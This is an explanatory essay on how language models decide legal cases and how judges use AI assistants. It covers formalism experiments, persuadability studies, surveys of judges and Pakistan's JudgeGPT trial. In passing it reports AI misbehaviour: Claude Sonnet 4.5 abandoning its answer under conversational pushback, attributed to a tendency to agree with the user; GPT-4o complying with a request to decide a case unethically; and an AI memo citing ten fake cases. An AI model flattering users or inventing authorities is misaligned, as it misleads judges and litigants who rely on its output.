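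Most lawyers would probably start from Nebraska law, but the comment says only that it is "likely" to apply. The brief for Kansas law argued that the earlier cases had spread across several states, whereas this accident and its injuries happened entirely in Kansas. It also cited *Peters v. Peters*, in which a Hawaii court applied Hawaiian law to an accident involving a New York couple, partly because they had bought insurance through a local car rental agency. One judge found such points convincing, since Parker had spent a long time in hospital and rehabilitation in Kansas and the car had come from a Kansas rental agency. The judge called the argument from the shared home state "trivial" given so many Kansas contacts.

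Posner and Saran are not sure that such a ruling is wrong, since the Restatement and the cases allow departures for several reasons, including the court's view of which state has the better law. If they are right, a South Dakota judge who refused to apply the cap may have been using the discretion that the standard gives. The opinion favouring Kansas law is a poor example, though, because the judge speculated that the defendant lived in Nebraska only because he had been in prison, when the file said that both parties had lived there all their lives. Posner and Saran list this among the judges' factual errors in their appendix.

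Klerman and Spamann answer that South Dakota's courts have turned the standard into something close to a rule by applying the law of the shared home state. Korobkin described this process using the example of apartments without heat. Two decisions seem too few to conclude that the process is complete, and neither involved a car accident in which everything happened in one state.

If the standard allows either result, only the Wyoming cases show whether judges follow the law. Ten of the 13 judges there did, so GPT-5's advantage in accuracy would rest on three judges. GPT-5's South Dakota answers would also have to be interpreted differently. In those cases, 48 federal judges split 22 to 26 over whether to apply the law of the shared home state, while GPT-5 applied it in all 100 runs. The GPT-5 explanation that Posner and Saran print dismisses *Peters* as distinguishable and gives no sign that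 the question was close. But the prompt asked for a single paragraph, and the human opinion printed beside it, which also chose Nebraska law, expresses no more doubt.

### Why the models might stay close to the written law

Posner and Saran's main explanation is that models learn from an "official story" of judging. Opinions, textbooks and ordinary accounts of the legal system describe judges as applying rules, and seldom report what else influenced them. The researchers therefore did not train GPT-4o further on published opinions, from which a model could hardly learn to respond to sympathies that judges do not mention. They also suggest that developers have built in safeguards that favour following the law. When asked to decide a case unethically, GPT-4o objected, then complied but surrounded its opinion with disclaimers.

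The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers could neither inspect the training texts nor remove the safeguards. Courts and lawyers have written a great deal about the unfairness of damages caps, and several models avoided the cap much as the judges did. Posner and Saran suggest that the models picked up this view from their training data. If so, a model can absorb a moral objection to the formal law when enough people have written it down, but it will have more difficulty with considerations that judges act on without stating. These include some of the situational judgment that Llewellyn valued.

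Law students, like the models, have learned the official account of judging without much experience of practice. In his lecture, Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. *Judge AI* goes further and argues that GPT-4o's resemblance to the students decisively contradicts the theory that it judges better than professionals. That seems too strong. Students could be worse judges in general and still handle this appeal better, because law schools teach them to ignore irrelevant facts about a defendant. The experiments cannot settle whether a more formalist judge is a better one.

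The human samples are small. Only two judges decided the Wyoming version in which the accident happened in Kansas and the defendant was the sympathetic party. The 200 runs of GPT-5 resemble 200 answers from one person, so they show how consistent GPT-5 was on this file but tell us little about how it would handle other files. Posner and Saran accept this and say they wanted to measure the model's average response rather than simulate 200 judges.

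GPT-4o is also an old model. Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes experiment 14 times with other models and settings, and in 12 of these the votes were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy had some effect in a few models that could read the whole file. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, at one setting, were more lenient toward Horvat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at one setting, was harsher. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries had removed the details that made Horvat sympathetic. This seems inconsistent with their description of the experiment, in which those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, and GPT-4o received both in full.

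Gemini 3 Pro showed no sympathy effect. Its votes differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average and from the students' by 33. A model that always followed the precedent would differ from the judges by about 58 points and from the students by about 35. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore much stricter than the students, who departed from a precedent favouring reversal more often than not.

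GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the newest models in the two replications, and developers have released stronger ones since. Both are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In the car accident case, they stayed closer to the designated law than any older model. This gives some reason to expect similar results from their successors, at least where the file contains a clear legal answer.

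### When the better advocate wins

Many contested cases have no designated answer, and the lawyers on the two sides are seldom equally good. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how models judge such cases, using 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models of differing ability together wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty model judges, which differed in the model used or in how much it reasoned, then read the facts with one argument from each side and named a winner.

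The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. If the quality of advocacy made no difference, each advocate should therefore have won about half the time against any other. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from this as

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of wins for the two advocates and $n$ is the number of cases between them. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the result is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means that the advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means that the same advocate always won.

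All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and about 70% of the time. In the most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and over 90% of cases, depending on the judge model. Even with GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, it won roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases.

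As Suttle and Lillis stress, judges ought to be open to good arguments, so some persuadability is desirable. A better advocate may find a point that the other missed, or may only present the same point more attractively. To separate the two, the researchers showed some advocates the arguments that lawyers had made in the case. If the weaker advocates were losing for lack of good points, this should have helped them. It did help a little, but the stronger advocates kept most of their advantage, which suggests that much of it came from presentation.

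The order of the arguments also affected the outcome, though it has no legal significance. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties in one pairing, the winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, in 14% to 17% with GPT-5.1, and in 58% with a very small model using minimal reasoning. Some of the smaller models looked hard to persuade in the main experiment, apparently only because they could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

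Another test is relevant to judges who argue with a chatbot. The researchers had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. With 8,000 tokens (small units of text) available for reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of cases when it read the argument without its earlier decision, and in 55% when it saw both as a conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute this difference to a tendency to agree with the user, which developers can create when they train models to be helpful. GPT-5.1 instead changed its answer less often when it saw its earlier decision.

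The main trials had no human judges for comparison, so they don't show that models are easier to persuade than people. They do limit what one can conclude from GPT-5's perfect record, because GPT-5 followed a designated law that the authorities in the file supported, and the same researchers wrote both briefs it read. When legal authority does not settle a case, the quality of the written arguments has more influence on a model's answer. That could hurt a litigant with a good case and a poor lawyer, because the brief may leave out the strongest points, which a judge could ask about at a hearing.

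### The same answer to a question that has many

Reasonableness is the most common legal standard, and there is often no correct answer to look up. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked about 25 quantities, such as how long a police traffic stop should take. They surveyed 500 people, asking about half for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. They also asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable amount, 20 times each.

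The models' typical answers generally fell within the range of people's answers, but the models' answers usually varied much less. The models almost always said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering an apartment. Most also gave $50 as the price of a permit for a demonstration in a public park, while people's answers typically differed from the median by about $75. Patel and colleagues point out that the models were treating a standard as if it were a rule. The 24-hour figure probably appears in many leases and legal guides, so a program that predicts text would tend to produce it whatever the circumstances.

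The models were not uniform on every question, and they disagreed far more than people did about how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation. Their median answer was 90 days, compared with 10 for the people surveyed. They also allowed more time before a criminal trial, a median of 12 weeks compared with 6, and thought a car manufacturer should spend 5% of its profits on extra safety features, where people said 15%. Patel and colleagues see signs that the models favour government and corporations, but they did not design the questions to detect this and call the finding preliminary. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and better educated people.

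This study is weaker evidence about courts than the experiments with full case files. The prompt gave the models no facts about the landlord or the tenant and told them to give only a number, without reasoning, and the people surveyed were not judges. But the results show that models can converge on one figure without writing reasons, which suggests that the tendency comes from their training rather than from having to write an opinion.

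### Different answers to the same question

Models also sometimes give different answers when nothing of legal importance has changed. Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, put 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. Harvard Law School reports that irrelevant information affected the answers. Telling a model that red is the best colour in the world, for example, influenced whether it classed a tomato as a vegetable. *Silicon Formalism* cites a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the legal disputes, even with identical wording and the models' randomness set to zero.

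Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found that models' answers to constitutional questions were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to counterarguments. They concluded that people who interpret the Constitution face much the same theoretical choices whether or not they use a model. A judge who asks a model what the drafters of a clause intended has already made one of those choices, and she may not realise this from reading the answer.

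GPT-5's 200 consistent rulings seem to contradict this evidence. Posner and Saran checked for the problem by changing the prompt to tell GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment and which facts they had varied, and it still chose the designated law every time. The older GPT-4o was less consistent. When they repeated the war crimes experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 individual results changed, although the overall pattern did not.

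The difference probably comes partly from the models and partly from the cases. In the car accident file, a rule or a comment backed by precedent favoured one result, while the appeals that Suttle and Lillis used had divided experienced judges. So a model's answers seem most consistent when the written authorities mostly agree. In a closer case, a judge who asks only once will not see that a different order of arguments might have reversed the answer.

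Chen suggests using this instability as a test. If many models give the same answer to many versions of a question, as they do when asked whether a car is a vehicle, the meaning may be clear. The test might work for ordinary words, but it would be risky for standards. Nearly all the models in Patel and colleagues' study agreed on 24 hours' notice, even though a standard of reasonable notice sets no number of hours.

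## How could an AI draft or research answer change a judge's decision?

In the experiments with GPT-5 and the other models, the model decided the case alone, whereas judges who use an AI assistant make the decision themselves and consult the assistant along the way. The assistant's influence depends on what they ask for and how settled their own view is when they ask.

### How many judges use AI, and for what

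The best figures on judges' use of AI come from American federal judges. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a short survey to 502 randomly chosen judges, and 112 replied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one daily or weekly. They relied more on tools built into legal research services, such as Westlaw's, than on general chatbots.

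Among the 110 judges who answered a survey question about what they used AI for, 30.0% used it for legal research and 15.5% used it to review documents. Only two judges (1.8%) used it to draft documents that they file in cases, such as orders and opinions. Five (4.5%) said they used it to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions. The survey did not explain the option "make decisions", so it is unclear what those two meant.

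Thirty-three judges used AI for research, but only five said it informed their decisions. Some of the others may ask it only about side issues, as one respondent described. Still, a judge who asks AI which cases control a question and then follows those cases has let the answer inform her decision, even if she thinks of it as research.

AI output also reaches judges through other people. Judges reported that clerks and other staff used AI for research in 39.8% of chambers, and several did not know what their staff did with AI. One judge used no AI tools but received results from a spouse who did. Another judge's clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The AI memo cited eleven cases, ten of which were fake.

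According to LawSites, a blog about legal technology, the survey's overall margin of error is about nine percentage points. That figure does not account for the possibility that judges with strong opinions about AI were more likely to reply. Only six appeals judges answered. AI tools have improved a good deal since December 2025, so these numbers are probably too low by now.

*Judicial use of generative AI*, from the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC), summarises hour-long interviews with 13 state and federal judges in ten states, all early adopters of AI. They used it in different ways but agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* adds that several treated AI like an intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew. Some had stopped using it for legal research because checking the answers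 took as long as doing the research. Those who had tried it for drafting opinions did so only after they had decided the case.

A judge who asks an AI only familiar questions can more easily catch a wrong answer. But the answers will mostly restate what she already thinks, in better prose, and may leave her more confident than she should be.

### Before, during and after the decision

Many judges turn to AI before they have a view of the case. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, told the *Washington Post* that he uploads the filings before a hearing and gets back a timeline and a list of the parties' claims (Wu 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). He may also ask for questions to put to a lawyer or weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, asks an AI tool for the controlling California authorities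 on a subject. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, calls AI a "thought partner" in the *ABA Journal* article *How do judges use generative AI*. In technical cases, she asks it what a judge should ask the litigants. She says some of the suggestions are junk, but they give her another angle.

Other judges consult a chatbot while they are deciding, usually because they are stuck. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman suspect that judges will use language models most in hard cases. Easy cases give judges little reason to ask, although most researchers expect the benefits to come in routine ones. If the three are right, judges will consult AI most where the law leaves more than one answer open, which is also where models' answers are least stable.

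A judge may ask an AI for a draft after deciding a case. Rodriguez sometimes does this in areas of law he knows well. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, compares such a draft to a template to which he can add facts, case law and findings. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, in southern China, where judges decided the outcome and then prompted a language model to justify it. The University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People* describes systems in Chinese courts that produce reasons from a judge's yes-or-no answers on the disputed issues.

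Some judges use AI only after they have written the judgment. Sir Colin Birss, who heads the Chancery Division of the High Court in England, said in a speech, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), that he gives his finished judgments to a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot and asks it to find internal inconsistencies. He does not always agree with the results, but they have led him to clarify wording. In Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, he hinted that having the technology write rulings from scratch would go too far. A part-time judge quoted in the journalist Rozenberg's *Judging AI* has asked language models to check all of the judge's published judgments for bias and changes of tone.

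Birss's method leaves little room for AI to change the result, since he has already found his reasons and can ignore any suggestion. AI might still affect how the judgment reads. Sometimes two paragraphs are in tension because the case was close, and a judge who edits out the tension removes a sign of that. An inconsistency check also covers only what the judge wrote, so it will not restore a fact she left out.

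### What Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the American South, has given the most detailed account of a judge consulting a chatbot while deciding a case. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the parties disputed whether James Snell's installation of an in-ground trampoline, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden border, was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Newsom agreed with the court's decision but wrote separately about how he had approached that word. *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (Losey, 2024) reprints the whole opinion.

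Newsom began with dictionaries but could not find a single criterion for landscaping that worked. Requiring it to be natural would exclude walkways, and requiring it to be decorative would exclude levelling a yard to keep water out of a basement, which he had once done himself and had thought of as landscaping. He then looked at photographs of Snell's project, and nothing in them struck him as landscaping. "The problem, of course, was that I couldn't articulate why," he wrote, adding that gut-instinct decisions had always given him "the willies".

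Judge Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping." The answer covered both decorative and practical changes to land, including paths, fences and water features, which matched his own impression of how people talk. Worried that he liked the definition only because he agreed with it, he then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was yes. The answer from Google's chatbot, then called Bard, was that it depended on how broadly one defined the word and that there was no right or wrong answer. Newsom reported that, based on both answers, the work "just might be" landscaping.

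Newsom thus had two conflicting intuitions. He felt that people use the word broadly, but also that this project was something else. ChatGPT's answers gave him a fluent defence of the first intuition, but he could not explain the second. He does not say how he would have ruled on the word, and the court did not have to decide. Snell lost because his insurance application, which was part of the policy under Alabama law, had denied that he did any "recreational or playground equipment construction".

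That ground suggests that Newsom may have had a reason for his reaction to the photographs. A trampoline is play equipment, and the application treated building play equipment as a separate kind of work. A judge who kept asking why the photographs looked wrong might have found this distinction, but would have had less reason to keep asking if she had a well-written explanation of why the project counted as landscaping.

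Newsom printed his questions and the full answers in an appendix so others could check them. When researchers at the University of Melbourne repeated the trampoline question in April 2025 with a newer version of ChatGPT, the answer began with the qualification that it "kind of depends on the context". Nielsen and colleagues object that a chat window shows one answer from one model and hides how much the answers vary. In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom put his questions to several models several times. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Use of Generative A.I. Technology in Judicial Decision Making*, he counted the small differences between answers as an advantage because they resemble the variation in people's everyday speech. This is a fair point about definitions, but it is less reassuring when one answer is "yes" and another is "it depends".

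Newsom also concluded that his first question had been the better one. He thought models were good at showing how people use a word, but that judges should not ask them to apply it to the facts. Joshua Deahl, a judge in Washington, D.C., came closer to doing that in a 2025 dissent. He had to consider whether everyone knows that leaving a dog in a car on a hot day is harmful, and whether that was clear beyond a reasonable doubt. ChatGPT's answer was firmly that it was very harmful, but for a dog left outside in the cold it only listed factors. Deahl took this difference as support for treating the danger of the hot car as common knowledge. The Melbourne researchers later put the same scenarios to two models. ChatGPT's answer supported his inference, but Claude's was that neither scenario met the criminal standard.

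### How the text can move the decision

An assistant can influence a judge most simply through what it selects. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) describes testing this, partly by accident, after a trial over a Texas election law with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcripts. After publishing his own ruling on the free speech claims, he asked Merlin, a document tool running on a 2024 version of Claude, to draft an opinion on a restriction on people paid to canvass voters. Merlin produced twelve pages, two or three of them relevant, and applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, as he had. But the parties had disagreed about the test, and Rodriguez suspected that Merlin had used the plaintiffs' version simply because they had filed more briefs. A judge who had not done her own research would have seen only a confident statement of the law.

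Rodriguez's second attempt worked much better. He limited the request to findings of fact and told Merlin what to cover, including examples of witnesses' difficulty and confusion in interpreting the restriction and conclusions showing how it had limited the plaintiffs' speech. Merlin returned ten pages of specific and accurate examples. Rodriguez acknowledged that he had built some judgments and assumptions into the request. One was that the restriction had limited speech. This did no harm because he had already decided the case. If he had sent the same request before deciding, he would have received accurate examples that mostly supported one side.

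He described a similar request to Wu. In a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would upload everything and ask for any statements that appear discriminatory. This is a sensible way to search thousands of pages, but the judge should also ask for evidence that the employer had another reason for firing the worker. She might not think to do so if the first answer looks complete.

The way a judge frames her question can also affect her decision. In the case of the leaking roof, she might ask an assistant whether an apartment with water coming into the bedroom is habitable, or whether a landlord is responsible for a leak that the tenant never reported. An answer to the first question would focus on the condition of the rooms and an answer to the second on notice, so both could be accurate and still favor different sides. Lawyers frame the question in their briefs too, but the judge usually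 sees a different framing in the other side's brief.

A proposed result or figure can then act as an anchor, as the $10 million demand did when judges valued the schoolteacher's arm. Nielsen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which an arbitrary figure affected sentences at least as much as precedent did. An assistant's figure could be harder to resist than an arbitrary one because it comes with reasons. It may also contain information about what other courts award, in which case the judge should move some way toward it.

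Rodriguez mentions the dangers of anchoring and of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept a result because it fits what one already believes. Anchoring is probably the greater danger when a judge consults the AI before forming a view, and confirmation bias when she consults it afterward.

A well-organised draft can influence a judge even if it contains no number. In Simon's experiments, people's views of the arguments gradually shifted toward one side as they approached a decision. A draft opinion presents the arguments as if that shift had already happened. If it concludes that the electric bicycle is allowed in the park, it may give the moped precedent only one sentence. The judge can still disagree, but she has to reconstruct the other side's case from a text that makes it look weak.

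Finally, a judge who receives a draft does not have to write one, so she may never discover that her decision "won't write". A language model can write an opinion for the tenant and, if asked, another for the landlord, so a judge who asks only for the one she wants gets no warning that her decision is hard to justify. The researchers who studied the Shenzhen court, quoted by Nielsen and colleagues, found that the model's arguments always supported the judge's initial decision, so judges could easily overlook errors that favoured it. Liu's earlier finding that judges' bias grew when they delegated the reasons gives this worry some independent support.

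AI can shift a judge's decision toward reasons she can articulate if she consults it early. If she consults it late, it can instead supply reasons for a hunch she has not tested. The judges who sympathised with the father in the passport case could have had a learned reading of the forgery statute within a minute, without asking whether it should also help the cartel's man. A judge who has always written her own opinions has more to lose from using AI than one who edits clerks' drafts, though she may also have the heaviest workload and save the most time.

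### Discretion flattening

In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, Karin Schwartz (2026), a California judge, describes a risk that remains even if an AI tool makes no mistakes. She calls it "discretion flattening", meaning that analysis by AI can hide or narrow the room that the law leaves to the judge. Suppose an assistant finds the right authorities, summarises the facts correctly, goes through the relevant factors and recommends a defensible result. That result may look more inevitable than it is, and the judge may not notice that the assistant has reduced a range of permissible outcomes to a single preferred one.

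Schwartz writes that AI may flatten a judge's perception of discretion, so that she does not realise how much choice she has. It may also flatten the exercise of discretion, when a judge knows she has a choice but considers only possibilities near the one the AI proposed. In Schwartz's example, a legal test lists several factors that point in different directions, and the assistant explains why one result is better on balance. No formula set the factors' weights, so Schwartz considers weighing them to be the act of judging.

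The first effect could occur with the six-feature test from *Tunkl*. If an assistant reports that four features are present and concludes that the liability clause is void, a hurried judge may mistake this for a calculation. The second could occur in sentencing. A judge who knows she can choose any sentence from probation to three years, and who reads a proposal of 24 months, may think carefully about whether to impose 22 or 26 months and never seriously consider probation.

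Either way, an appeals court would probably not intervene, because the law allowed the judge to reach that result. Any flattening of differences between judges would therefore be hard to see in a single case. It would show up, if at all, when many judges who could have decided differently from one another stopped doing so.

Schwartz acknowledges the objection that a forceful brief or a clerk's persuasive memorandum can also narrow a judge's sense of her options. Rodriguez makes a similar point in defence of AI. He notes that judges could always copy the winning side's brief instead of doing their own research, so uncritical copying is not "exclusive to AI".

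Schwartz answers that people tend to give machines more authority. She cites a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore, in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. She also cites *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, the puzzles that the Florida judges had found difficult. Schwartz reports that people did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and that using it made them more confident even after bad advice.

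This evidence is only indirectly relevant to her concern. The puzzles had correct answers, so the researchers could tell when people had trusted the AI too much. A judge who adopts a reasonable proposal in a discretionary case has made no measurable error. Schwartz accepts that cognitive surrender is a different phenomenon and says only that it may make flattening worse. It is also unclear how far the 2019 result applies to judges, who have read a great deal about invented citations and may distrust AI more than the public does.

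Her answer to the objection also omits what may be the larger differences. Briefs normally come in pairs, and each lawyer is paid to attack the other's account, so a judge who reads both will at least learn that there are two sides. A clerk's memorandum is more like an AI analysis, because both give a single recommendation from a supposedly neutral source. But clerks differ from one another, so if one always overrates a certain factor, that affects one judge's chambers. A widely used model could tilt hundreds of judges in the same direction, perhaps toward requiring 24 hours' notice from every landlord. A judge can also ask a clerk why she rejected an alternative and expect her to remember considering it, whereas a model's explanation is less reliable.

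A judge can ask an AI assistant for the strongest opinion on the other side and have it in a minute, without asking a tired clerk to argue against her own work. The same tool can narrow a judge's view or widen it, depending on whether she asks for one result or several. Schwartz discloses that she used legal AI tools in preparing her article, so she is not arguing that judges should avoid them.

### An illustration with invented numbers

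Whether a judge should move toward an assistant's proposal depends on how good her own judgment is and how much the proposal leaves out. A simple model with invented numbers makes this precise.

Suppose the right prison sentence for an offender has two parts. The first follows from facts anyone can state, such as the offence, the criminal record and the usual range. The second depends on something about the offender that a good judge perceives but cannot put into words. It lengthens some sentences and shortens others, typically by T months. The judge perceives both parts imperfectly, so her own figure typically misses the right sentence by S months. The assistant proposes only the first part and gets it exactly right. The judge then settles on a weighted average, with weight w on the assistant's figure and 1 − w on her own.

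Suppose the factors that can be put into words support a sentence of 30 months, which is the assistant's figure, but something the judge saw at the hearing makes 18 months right. On her own she would impose 22 months, an error of 4. If she gives the assistant's figure a weight of 0.8, she will impose 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 22 = 28.4 months, an error of 10.4. For a second offender, only the factors that can be put into words matter, so 30 months is right. The judge dislikes him and would impose 45 months on her own. Giving the assistant's figure the same weight brings her sentence to 33 months and reduces her error from 15 months to 3.

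Over many cases, the average of the squared errors is

$$(1-w)^2S^2 + w^2T^2$$

The first term is what remains of the judge's own error. The second is the cost of ignoring part of what she had perceived. The total is smallest when

$$w = \frac{S^2}{S^2+T^2}$$

so a judge should lean on the assistant more when her own errors are large and less when the unstatable part is large. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the average squared error. It also gives the typical gap between two judges who sentence the same offender separately.

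| Judge's own error (S) | Unstatable part (T) | Weight on the assistant (w) | Typical error | Typical gap between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 0 | 12 | 17 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 0.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 0 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 0.8 | 9.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 0.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

In the first pair of rows, the judges are erratic and little about the offender is hard to put into words. A weight of 0.8 is best, and it cuts the typical error by more than half. In the next two rows, the judges are perceptive and much about the offender is hard to put into words. The same weight makes their sentences worse, and the best weight for them is 0.2.

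The judges agree with one another much more in both cases. A weight of 0.8 removes four-fifths of the gap between them, whatever S and T are. If a court introduced an assistant and found its sentences becoming more alike, it could not tell from this whether they had also become more accurate. It would need independent evidence of what the right sentences were, which courts seldom have. Without that evidence, the conditions for skilled intuition offer a rough guide. S is probably large when a judge guesses whether a witness is lying and smaller when she estimates how long a trial will take.

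The formula depends on several assumptions. One is that the judge's errors are unrelated to the unstatable part. If she tends to miss the features that are hard to describe, the formula no longer holds. She must also form her own figure before reading the proposal. Otherwise the proposal will pull her figure toward 30 months, and she will give it more weight than she realises. The calculation of the gap between two judges also assumes that their errors are independent of each other, which is false if both feel the same sympathy. Finally, the assistant may be wrong about the statable part. If it typically misses by 6 months, the typical error in the second row rises from 5.4 to 7.2 months.

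The largest assumption is that a right sentence exists. Dworkin would have accepted this, at least in principle. But if the law allows any sentence between 18 and 30 months and none is better than another, there is no error to measure, and the formula cannot be used to decide how much weight the assistant deserves. Schwartz's concern would still apply, because a judge can fail to notice that she had a choice even when every option was acceptable.

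## What happened when judges decided with AI help?

To tell whether AI leads judges to rely less on their sense of the situation and more on reasons they can put into words, a researcher would have to know how judges ruled with and without an assistant, and which features of each case influenced them. Courts seldom keep records that show this. Most studies have instead measured how fast people worked, how well they wrote, or how often they followed advice. Some of the results better fit a different worry, that AI supplies reasons for decisions judges have already made.

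### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

The first large field experiment took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Pakistan's trial courts had about 1.9 million pending cases in 2024. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. They tested it with 1,559 volunteers, about half of all trial judges.

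JudgeGPT looked like an ordinary chatbot and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge typed a question, the program searched 128,292 court decisions and 943 statutes by keyword and passed the ten best-matching passages to the model. The answer cited these passages in footnotes, which the judge could open to check the original text. The model had hidden instructions to help with research, summaries, drafting, translation and administrative tasks, and to cite only the cases it received. Because the search matched keywords, a judge's phrasing could affect which precedents she saw.

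The researchers assigned judges to three groups at random. The academy wanted most judges to get both the tool and a course on using it, so the groups were very unequal in size.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Logins per judge by week 40 | Prompts per judge by week 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool course | 1,197 | yes | using JudgeGPT in court work | almost 60 | more than 200 |
| General course | 180 | yes | law and technology | about 20 | fewer than 50 |
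| Control | 182 | no | law and technology | none | none |

Both courses had six online lectures. In the tool course, which ran in the evenings over three weeks, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT and learned to check its answers against the sources. Judges who had the tool without this course used it much less.

In a survey about three months after the courses, 55% of the control judges said they used GPT or other AI systems in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT and its course with whatever AI tools the control judges had found for themselves, rather than with judging without AI.

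### More cases resolved

Pakistan publishes case statistics by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues could not count how many cases each group resolved. Instead, they calculated the share of each district's judges who took the tool course in the first round, in March 2024, and tested whether districts with a larger share resolved more cases that year, relative to their own earlier years. They estimate that a district with the median share, about 20% of its judges, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200. Judges with JudgeGPT did not report longer hours or a heavier workload.

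This comparison is weaker than a direct one between randomly chosen groups. Judges volunteered for the programme, so districts with many enthusiastic judges would tend to have a larger share of trained ones, and those judges might have been clearing cases faster for other reasons. This explanation is less likely because districts with larger shares had looked much like the others and had shown little sign of pulling ahead before 2024. The 2024 figures also cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the course, because the judges who had the tool and only a general course did not start until February 2025.

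The effect is surprisingly large given how little the judges used JudgeGPT. Taken literally, the estimate means that a district would resolve about 9,200 more cases a year if all its judges took the course, nearly a third of the average district's total. But the trained judges sent JudgeGPT only about 200 prompts each in 40 weeks, while an average judge in the trial would have decided around 1,100 cases. That is one prompt for every five or six cases, so each prompt would have to save a lot of work to explain the effect. Perhaps judges reused drafts as templates, or applied what they had learned to other chatbots.

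The paper's summary statistics also list the largest share of trained judges in a district as 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be only a labelling mistake, but if the analysis used such values, a few districts could account for much of the result. The estimate stayed positive when Mehmood and colleagues left out any one region. They also found that courts resolved more cases when they used the number of trained judges instead of the share, though this estimate was less precise. The programme probably did help courts resolve more cases, but the figure of 6.3% is much less certain, and so is the estimated saving of $38.50 for every dollar spent, which depends on it.

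The rate of appeals did not rise. Parties appealed about 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases, and the rate was less than 1% lower in districts with a typical share of trained judges, though the statistical evidence for this fall is weak. These appeals went to other judges within the district courts, and it may take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions. Losing parties appeal when they think they can win, so a more fluent opinion might discourage an appeal without being any more correct. Even data on reversals would not reveal discretion flattening.

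### What the opinions looked like

Pakistan does not systematically digitise trial judgments, so the researchers collected about 4,000 from the judges as part of the courses and compared several features of the text. The last column of the table gives approximate 95% ranges, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Feature of the opinions | Control judges | Estimated change with JudgeGPT and the tool course | Plausible range |
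|---|---|---|---|
| Text that a detection program classed as AI-written | 15% | +8.5 points | 0 to +17 |
| Length in words | 1,848 | −104 | −537 to +329 |
| References to statutes and precedents | 7.4 | −2.9 | −9 to +3 |
| Later opinion preferred to an earlier one | 42% | +17 points | 0 to +34 |

The ranges are wide because most of these comparisons include only 259 judges, and the one on AI-written text includes only 191. Under a more cautious test in the paper, the increase in AI-written text and the gain in quality could each be due to chance.

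GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, assessed the quality of the opinions by comparing pairs that the same judge had written before and after the programme. For each pair, it picked the better opinion on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. It chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges who took the tool course, and in 42% for control judges. Two Pakistani lawyers also rated 90 of the pairs. The model's choices matched theirs 71% of the time, and the lawyers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

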